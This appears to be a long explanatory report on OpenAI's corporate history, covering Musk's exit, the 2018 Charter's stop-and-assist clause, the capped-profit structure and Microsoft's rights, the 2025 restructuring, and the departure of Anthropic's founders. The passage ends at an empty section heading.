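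Brockman and Sutskever had raised one objection in September, writing that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI adds that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. A merger would also have given Musk much of the control that Brockman and Sutskever had just refused him. In his November notes, Brockman most favoured a for-profit company of their own, but he ranked the nonprofit above Tesla.

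Musk announced his departure to the staff on February 20, 2018. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue the billions they thought they could raise, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He had not formally resigned by March 25, when Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a note. In December, Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

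### How each side tells it

Musk's lawyers cut the words in the 2017 call notes that showed his interest in a for-profit company. OpenAI restored them, but it has been selective too. In its January 2026 post, it responded to the accusation about lying but left out Brockman's remarks about making a billion dollars. In the summary in its December 2024 post, OpenAI included the warning to Musk about absolute control but not the questions to Altman, which appear only in the full email below. It also wrote there that Musk predicted certain failure in January 2018 "unless we merged into Tesla". His email that day still allowed for expanding OpenAI, and he narrowed the choice to Tesla the next morning. Gonzalez Rogers made a similar mistake by attributing the phrase "cash cow" to Musk and placing it in the 2017 talks.

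Musk claims that his co-founders deceived him into funding OpenAI, but he had made most of his donations before the assurances of late 2017. He testified that he began that year to suspect he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly donations. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman covered the gap. After leaving the board, Musk paid just under $10 million more in office rent, continuing until September 2020. Yet in March 2018 Zilis had told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. Musk can fairly reply that he did not know how much OpenAI would later move out of the nonprofit.

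OpenAI's claim that Musk left because it refused him control is mostly right about the autumn of 2017, but less complete about February 2018, when he also seems to have believed that OpenAI would fail. He wrote this to the people running it, and repeated it ten months after leaving, when he was no longer bargaining for a seat.

Musk has a stronger complaint about the charity itself, although the jury found that his claims came too late, as Bennett and Holmes discussed on PBS. In his September 20 email, he told the others they could either start something of their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He did not offer to let them build a for-profit company on the charity's staff and research without him. Brockman understood the difference, since seven weeks later he called doing that morally bankrupt.

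## What OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised and why it was written

In April 2018, two months after Musk announced his departure, OpenAI published a one-page statement of principles called the Charter. Altman had sent Musk a draft on April 2, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. OpenAI's leaders had spent the previous autumn arguing over who should control AGI. In the Charter, they told the public how they intended to address that question and promised that in some circumstances they would stop trying to be the first to build AGI.

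### The mission and the four principles

The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2015 OpenAI had written of reaching human performance on virtually every intellectual task. The Charter's test is economic, and a system has to outperform people to pass it. The draft Altman sent to Musk had "creative work", but the published version omits "creative", so the measure also covers routine and manual labour. OpenAI did not explain how to count "most". It could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and each would give a different date for the arrival of AGI.

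OpenAI then says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build it. This means OpenAI could give up the race without failing its mission.

The Charter then sets out four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone the law obliges to put another's interests first, and the beneficiary can usually sue. Humanity can't sue, but state attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, as Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring. OpenAI also says it expects to need "substantial resources", and promises to minimize,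 but not to avoid, conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

Under "long-term safety", OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. The same section contains the stop-and-assist clause.

Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have influence, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. This is in tension with its promise to stop competing. Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and the other signatories resolve this by treating competition as a means, which OpenAI must drop whenever it gets in the way of the mission. That is the natural reading of the text, but a company that spends years collecting staff, customers and investors for a race will find it hard to leave, and OpenAI included nothing in the Charter to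 keep that option practical.

The last principle, cooperation, revises OpenAI's early promise of openness. The 2015 announcement had encouraged publication without any exception for dangerous work. In the Charter, OpenAI says it still publishes most of its research but expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards becomes more important. Sutskever had argued for this change inside OpenAI in January 2016, more than two years before the Charter made it public.

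OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. Its leaders also knew of a commercial reason, because Karpathy, in an email about a merger with Tesla, had warned that publishing might be helping Google. That argument may not have persuaded them, but the Charter doesn't mention it or allow OpenAI to keep research secret merely because a competitor could use it.

### The stop-and-assist clause

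OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If two laboratories are level near the end, each week one spends on testing gives the other a lead, so both are tempted to skip the tests. If one withdraws, the other has time to be careful, and if the first also lends its researchers and computers, the work may go faster and more safely.

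OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as an example of a typical trigger, so OpenAI could choose a different threshold without breaking its promise.

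Suppose that in early 2027 an invented rival, Meridian, tells OpenAI that it expects to have AGI by the end of 2028. OpenAI's forecasters put the chance of this at 55%, and its head of research puts it at 40%. Meridian has passed the Charter's example threshold only on the forecasters' estimate, and the Charter names nobody to choose between the two. OpenAI would need Meridian's unpublished results to make a better estimate, and Meridian may not want to show them to a competitor.

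Suppose that OpenAI's leaders accept the 55%, but put their own chance of success at 60%. The words "before we do" could refer either to which project came close first or to which will probably finish first. On the first reading, OpenAI has to stop if Meridian passed 50% a few months ahead of it. On the second, OpenAI can carry on.

Someone must also judge Meridian's values. If Meridian tested its models more thoroughly than OpenAI but one billionaire controlled it completely, it would seem safer than OpenAI to people who mainly fear losing control of AI, but would frighten those more worried about concentration of power. OpenAI did not say whose values "value-aligned" refers to, or which danger should count for more.

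If Meridian passes all these tests, OpenAI must still work out what it has promised. "Stop competing" could mean that it no longer trains larger models, or that it also stops selling ChatGPT. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over its chips and its best model. Meridian would have to agree to any of this.

The board of OpenAI's business would presumably make the decision, probably over investors' objections. The OpenAI Foundation could replace that board if it refused. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring a year later, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to overrule a decision they had taken part in.

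The clause also does not cover a careless rival. If the leading project ignores safety, the Charter gives OpenAI a reason to race harder. And OpenAI's leaders could sincerely believe throughout the race that no other project qualified.

### Who wrote it

OpenAI put no authors' names on the Charter, saying only that it included feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. The fullest account of the drafting is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article of April 2026. They discussed their reporting with Kate Klonick of Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). Farrow and Marantz report that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, has said he began drafting a charter in early 2018. He argued for the stop-and-assist clause over weeks of conversations with Altman and Brockman. In private notes, Amodei wrote that everything at OpenAI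 had become "a rotating set of schemes to raise money", and that OpenAI needed a clear statement of what it would and would not do.

An episode from the previous autumn helps explain why he wanted one. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that it could coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between them and the American government. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

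Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, and it suits him to claim that he wrote the most admirable promise OpenAI ever made. He could well have written the stop-and-assist clause, but an email from the time suggests he may not have been the only source of the idea. On January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity", almost the phrase that appeared in the Charter. He also wanted to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, borrowing a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. OpenAI, he wrote, was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", which is the thought behind the clause. Brockman may have picked it up from Amodei, since the two worked closely together, or he may have reached it independently and left Amodei to turn it into a rule.

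The Journal's reporters wrote that Amodei was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it. Their sources were current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but they didn't say which of these sources judged how much each man had contributed. The annoyance suggests that Amodei thought of the Charter as largely his own work while he was still at OpenAI and had no rival company to promote.

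### Why OpenAI wanted a charter

The simplest explanation for the Charter is that the people who wrote it feared a race. Brockman's January email supports this, because he expressed the fear privately, before there was a Charter to defend. So does the pact that, by Dastin's account, OpenAI proposed to DeepMind around 2019. People who thought the clause was only for show would hardly have taken such a similar proposal to their chief competitor.

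There is reason to doubt the promise, however. In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to build AGI first, and only seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. If they still thought so, they could have made the promise knowing that DeepMind would never count as "value-aligned". The later proposal to DeepMind makes this less plausible, but OpenAI was also the weaker of the two, so an agreement to finish together would have protected it against losing.

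The Charter also helped hold the staff together. Musk, OpenAI's best-known founder, had left, and between 10% and 20% of its 60 employees had lost their jobs in 2017 after he asked for a list of what each had contributed. The Journal reports that Altman and Amodei agreed in early 2018 that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. The Charter gave employees something to be loyal to other than the executives, and OpenAI later used it in roughly that way. The Next Web (2020), summarizing an investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, reported that employees' pay was tied to how well they adhered to the Charter and that Brockman recited it "like scripture".

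The leaders were also thinking about money. On March 25, eight days before Altman sent Musk the draft, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing. On April 23, soon after the Charter was published, she wrote that Altman wanted to begin a first round within four to six weeks. The line about needing substantial resources prepared readers for this. The rest of the Charter is a strange document to show investors, who would learn that the company might one day stop competing and give its work away. It makes more sense as reassurance for employees who were about to see investors arrive. The same text could serve both Amodei, who seems to have wanted principles that would restrain the fundraising, and Altman and Brockman, who needed principles that would make it acceptable.

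The harshest explanation is that the Charter was a recruiting document. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in a declaration attached to a brief that twelve former employees offered the court in Musk's lawsuit. According to Futurism, he wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smokescreen" to "attract and retain idealistic talent", and that it did not really limit the company's growth. Markov inferred this largely from his belief that Altman had lied to staff about restrictive exit agreements. By then he had gone to work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) noted. The judge declined to accept the brief, partly because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions then before her. Markov's declaration is better evidence of how the Charter looked to a disappointed former employee years later than of what its authors intended.

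But recruitment surely played some part. In the same January email, Brockman set out a plan for OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and wrote that pay was almost the only reason it lost candidates. An organization that can't match Google's salaries has to offer something else. Brockman could believe in the principles and also value them as a way to attract recruits.

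In a December 2018 interview quoted by Hedley and colleagues, Altman said that OpenAI's leaders had discussed things they would not do no matter how much money was involved, and had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable to that". The public would find it hard to do so for at least the stop-and-assist clause, because nobody outside OpenAI could establish that its conditions had been met.

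Fear of a race best explains why the clause exists, because the other purposes didn't require such a drastic promise. A milder charter would have reassured the staff and attracted recruits just as well, and would have worried investors less. The other purposes better explain why Altman and Brockman agreed to publish the promise, which required no sacrifice from them at the time.

### What happened to the clause

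OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. The board's brief merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 slightly resembled what the clause describes, but they happened because the board had fired Altman, not because it had concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

For several years OpenAI cited the promise as evidence of its good faith. In a draft announcement of March 2019, Altman wrote that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors received nothing. Amodei came to believe that the Microsoft deal that summer had betrayed most of the Charter. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the features of OpenAI's structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The next month Altman said in an interview that nonprofit control allowed OpenAI to stop competing and help someone else.

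When OpenAI proposed to end that control, Hedley and colleagues asked whether the new company would keep the promise. They also asked whether OpenAI's position was that none of the other leading AI companies shared its mission. The second question matters because a company that always takes that position will never have to stop. Farrow and Marantz suggest that the moment for the clause had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but they pass over the condition that another suitable project must be closer to AGI than OpenAI is.

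In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and reported that the commitment to step aside was gone. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the emphasis had moved towards economic questions, with a promise of "universal prosperity". Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to drop the clause, because it would remove the leading project's main competitor and so concentrate power in that project. Altman also had a commercial reason, since by then OpenAI had investors who would lose heavily if it stopped.

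OpenAI left the old promise in place when it published the new principles. The Charter was still on its website with the clause intact in June 2026, the latest date for which its wording is established. Apart from the loss of "creative", the wording barely differed from the draft Musk had read eight years before. That same month, OpenAI (2026) set out a public policy agenda that named five principles as the guide to its work, all taken from the April document. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told Farrow and Marantz that the company had diluted the Charter until it meant nothing.

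Some form of the race that the clause was meant to prevent has since begun. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) described a race-like rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic to build ever more powerful models. At the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different remedy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each further step. OpenAI could have kept its 2018 promise to stop competing without its rivals' consent, but this plan requires it.

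## OpenAI's 2019 move to a capped-profit company

In March 2019, eleven months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI's leaders said they needed billions of dollars, mostly for computers. Musk has since argued that they wanted to get rich.

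### How the structure worked

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, so OpenAI could offer its staff something like start-up stock. OpenAI (2019) said that it negotiated each limited partner's cap on returns in advance. It had set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

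OpenAI also wrote limits on investors' influence into its paperwork, which began with a large purple warning box. Everyone who signed agreed that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

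Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the eight-person board with five people who did not work for OpenAI. One of the five was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. (OpenAI's website now lists Zilis as a director on the day of the announcement. TechCrunch listed Sue Yoon instead in its report that day, and Zilis joined the board only in 2020, so someone seems to have changed the list.)

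The nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit company, but according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into that company. On these transfers, the announcement mentioned only that most of the staff now worked at the company.

### Why critics thought the cap would rarely bind

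Suppose someone invested $10 million in the first round. Their return was capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. If their stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, but if it would have paid $900 million, or 90 times the investment, the nonprofit would get none of it.

TechCrunch used the same $10 million stake to explain why some people thought the profits were limited in name only. It suggested a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved much the same. At 20 times, the nonprofit would have received $2.8 billion of the $3 billion, or $700 million of the $900 million. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) accused OpenAI of switching sectors "willy-nilly". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, recalled not sharing a post about the change widely at the time because "lots of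 people were yelling".

The cap would have no effect if OpenAI became a merely successful company. OpenAI answered that it was planning for AGI, which it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. In that case, nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit, and the cap's limitation would hardly matter. The argument is coherent but depends on AGI producing an enormous sum. An OpenAI witness testified that the total cap was "north of $250 billion", and the judge wrote that the company had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the rest.

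Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, made the same point as the critics in a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found among more than 200 court documents. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was writing privately to colleagues about a deal Microsoft was about to make, so she had little reason to exaggerate.

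At least one director also objected. Farrow and Marantz report in the New Yorker that Holden Karnofsky thought the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit and voted against it, according to notes from the time. The minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, but Amodei did not yet have a rival company to promote.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

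Microsoft had been a reluctant partner. In 2017 its executives refused to supply the computing for OpenAI's *Dota 2* project on the terms OpenAI wanted, because Microsoft would have lost too much money. OpenAI went to Google instead. In March 2018, when Altman described his commercial plans to Microsoft, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to GeekWire, Scott testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Hoffman, who turned out to be investing in the new company himself.

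By June 2019 Scott had looked into Google's lead in training AI models and become "very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to build its own AI, but Satya Nadella, the chief executive, sided with Scott. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it computing power than from the capped return.

On July 22, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. They would build supercomputers together, and OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling some "pre-AGI technologies". In Microsoft's press release (2019), Altman said it was crucial to deploy AGI "safely and securely", and Nadella promised to keep safety "front and center".

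Neither announcement included the less flattering terms. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion in profits, which was 20 times its investment. It also got the exclusive right to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had said that it would concentrate on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return. Licensing was a way to earn money without building products, but the pressure for revenue grew. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he would like "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal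 to keep Microsoft investing.

### The provision Amodei objected to

Amodei led OpenAI's safety team and had helped pitch the deal to Gates. According to Farrow and Marantz, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the stop-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to that one. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters he does not remember this.

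Microsoft's power was broader than the veto over a merger under the clause that Tech Brew describes in its summary of the article. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Under the partnership agreement, these decisions needed the consent of limited partners who together had contributed more than half the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any such decision on its own.

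But Microsoft could not order a merger or appoint a director. Nadella told jurors that the agreements did not give Microsoft operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had never refused a request for approval. That is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI probably would not have requested something it expected Microsoft to refuse.

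Under the provision, OpenAI could still have carried out the stop-and-assist clause by ceasing to train new models and helping a rival with safety research, without merging with it. But it would have needed Microsoft's consent to join the rival or dissolve, and its March announcement had described the promise as a willingness to merge. Microsoft would have had good reason to refuse, since it stood to lose its investment and its main source of advanced AI. If Microsoft, like the other investors, signed the agreement that put the Charter ahead of investors' interests, OpenAI could have argued that refusing consent broke that agreement, and a court might have had to decide.

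Amodei's "eighty per cent" is therefore too high for the Charter as a whole, because the provision did not affect most of it. The figure makes more sense as the reaction of someone who thought the stop-and-assist clause was the Charter's most important promise. Although Amodei now runs a competitor, the court documents support his claim that the approval rights existed, but they do not show whether Altman denied this to him in person.

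### Why OpenAI took investors' money

Good evidence supports OpenAI's own explanation, the cost of computing. On the day of the announcement, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". OpenAI then spent heavily on computing, as it had said it would. Within six months of the Microsoft deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to give billions as donations.

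OpenAI struggled to raise money even from investors. Altman told Scott in late 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the partnership's money the next summer, everyone else had contributed less than $180 million, even though first-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI would probably have found it even harder to raise such sums from donors.

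Fortune (2019) also pointed to the loss of Musk's money. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, so Microsoft's investment equaled 50 years of his donations. His departure may have made fundraising more urgent, but replacing his donations did not require billions. OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a for-profit company with him while he was still donating.

Musk's explanation that the motive was private enrichment fits Brockman better than Altman. In 2017 Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and Farrow and Marantz report that his stake is now worth about $20 billion. Altman took no direct equity, though he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. Staff equity is ambiguous evidence, because it could make employees rich and also help OpenAI hire people Google would pay far more.

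The height of the cap is more revealing. Hood called it "Sam's call", which suggests that Microsoft had not demanded it, and Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times its investment. OpenAI might therefore have been able to offer its first investors a lower cap. But those investors took their risk earlier and, unlike Microsoft, could not expect to earn money by selling computing to OpenAI, so they may have held out for more.

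The structure also looks like a compromise with the safety staff. Investors would not normally ask for a cap on their own profits or for a charter that could cost them their whole investment, so someone at OpenAI must have wanted these terms. Amodei's list shows that the safety team was bargaining. Altman agreed to Amodei's main demand, which shows that he thought the team worth satisfying. But Altman and Brockman also benefited from terms that kept investors from running the company. If the terms were meant to keep Amodei at OpenAI, they worked only until he left in 2020.

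The cost of computing best explains why OpenAI turned to investors, but it does not explain why the cap was so high. Records of how OpenAI settled on a cap of 100 times would help most in deciding between the explanations. Evidence that investors had turned down a cap of 20 times would support OpenAI's account of the cap. Musk's account would be stronger if OpenAI had offered 100 times unprompted and given its executives equally generous terms. Evidence that OpenAI made a serious but unsuccessful attempt to raise money from large donors in 2018 would also support OpenAI's case. Drafts of the partnership agreement could show whether the safety staff had to fight for the Charter's priority or the executives proposed it.

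### How the caps ended

OpenAI did lower the multiples in later rounds, at least for Microsoft.

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The 20% annual increase weakened the last cap, which would double in about four years. Before any increase, the three caps add up to $92 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected that return in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, according to GeekWire, so he seems to have thought that reaching the caps was plausible. Critics in 2019 had good reason to expect that the caps would rarely limit returns, but they underestimated how valuable OpenAI might become.

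In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT made the company famous, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal danger that a charity improperly serves private interests. This suggests that some of OpenAI's leaders had already come to see nonprofit control as an obstacle.

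In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered such changes. In September 2025 the two companies agreed in outline that Microsoft would own 32.5%, which the SoftBank round diluted to 27%.

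The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* explains that OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Blockport's *Nadella* reports that OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and neither of the two largest shareholders, the Foundation and Microsoft, took part, their stakes would have fallen to about 22% and 23%, respectively.

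Without the cap, the investor whose $10 million stake grew to $3 billion could keep all of it. The Foundation now gets a share of everything instead of whatever is left above the caps. If the caps had totalled $250 billion and the Foundation's stake stayed at 26%, an eventual payout of $300 billion would give the Foundation $78 billion, compared with $50 billion under the caps. A payout of $1 trillion would give it $260 billion instead of $750 billion. On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if the total is below about $340 billion, and worse if it is higher. Later investments probably raised the total of the caps, and with it this threshold. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its gains from the enormous success that OpenAI had used to justify the caps in 2019.

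OpenAI and Microsoft weakened another limit. Under their earlier agreement, Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The 2025 deal gave that decision to an independent panel, and the companies dropped the provision in 2026.

### The attorneys general and the critics

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, spent nearly a year negotiating over the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to object if OpenAI met several conditions. The Foundation had to keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors could consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation safety committee had to have the power to stop a model's release, and OpenAI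 had to give Jennings advance notice of major governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments.

These conditions are stricter than the ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance the mission against profit. However, the overlap between the two boards weakens these conditions.

Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. Nadella defended the partnership at trial, saying that Microsoft had taken a great risk on a laboratory nobody else would fund and had helped create "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". He is right about the size of its assets, but under cross-examination he said he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March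 2026, or of any grants it had made or research it had produced.

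## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei quit as OpenAI's vice president of research in December 2020, about a year and a half after the company took $1 billion from Microsoft. His sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left at about the same time, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Contrary Research counts 14 people who eventually followed Dario Amodei there.

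The usual explanation is that Anthropic's founders left because OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. People who worked with them also remember fights over promotions, credit and who could join which project. Dario Amodei now talks more about dishonesty than safety, and some coverage in 2026 treated this as a change in his account.

### What the founders have said

Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021. Neuron Makers' *The Schism* quotes a sentence in which the company called itself "an AI safety and research company" working on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI. A system is interpretable if researchers can work out why it produces a given output. Anthropic did not criticize OpenAI in that sentence.

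Amodei explained the departure more fully in an early interview that Contrary Research quotes. After making the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, he said, a group within OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers used more computing power. It also believed computing power was not enough, because "you don't tell the models what their values are" by adding more of it. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said.

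In this version, the founders left to pursue an idea with people they liked, which doesn't explain why they couldn't pursue it at OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders would have agreed with both beliefs. Sutskever had been arguing for more computing power since 2017, and the Charter promised research on making AGI safe.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that he left because he no longer trusted the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said that if you work for someone who is dishonest and "does not truly want to make the world better", you are contributing to "something bad".

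Reporters kept giving the older explanation. Kahn (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the founders left partly because OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in February that Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI wasn't focusing enough on safety.

In June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei what had really happened. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says the two sides had disagreed about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He found it hard to stay because he felt that people were dishonest and "not in it for the reasons that they say". He saw no point in arguing with someone he did not trust and who did not share his vision. He said each side had gone its own way and "we'll see who wins in the market".

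Anthropic adopted a blander tone when it filed to sell shares that October. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". On its page for investors, Anthropic quotes a passage of the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for disease. Companies rarely air old grievances in a prospectus, so the tone is weak evidence that the founders had stopped caring about theirs.

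### Whether distrust replaced safety

Miller (2026) reported on June 11, in *Dario Amodei Reveals Trust Issues Behind Departure from OpenAI*, that Amodei had acknowledged leaving because he lost trust in Altman, "rather than the previously cited safety disagreements".

The dates count against this. Amodei had already made the same complaint on the *Big Technology Podcast*, where he also called a remark by Nvidia's chief executive "an outrageous lie". Kahn quoted that phrase in an article on December 2, 2025, so the podcast probably came out at least six months before Miller's article. The episode was probably recorded in mid-2025, because in it Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at just over $4 billion, and by December the company was approaching $10 billion.

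In a June 2026 interview with Chang, Amodei still said that he had certainly had disagreements with OpenAI about safety. Business Today's report on the interview listed concerns about safety and governance among his reasons for leaving.

There is also some evidence that he distrusted Altman while he was still at OpenAI. By his account, he confronted Altman in June 2019 over the provision that let Microsoft block a merger, and Altman denied that the provision existed.

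Distrust of OpenAI's leaders and concern about safety overlap, because if AGI is dangerous and one person decides how a company tests and releases it, that person's honesty is a safety issue. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group had left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei had played a part. Brockman and Sutskever had reasoned similarly in 2017, when they decided that Musk's conduct in a negotiation made him a risky person to put in charge of AGI.

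But people also lose trust in a boss who breaks promises about promotions and reporting lines. When Amodei says he could not trust OpenAI's leaders, he may mean both kinds of complaint, and he has not said how much each mattered.

The emphasis of his account did change. In the early interview he praised the colleagues who left with him, and later he criticized the people they had left. As the founder of a new company, he had good reason at first to be tactful about a powerful competitor. By early 2026, he was calling OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff, and Anthropic was presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. His accusations had become useful marketing, which is a reason to rely more on what people did and wrote in 2020.

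### The quarrel inside OpenAI

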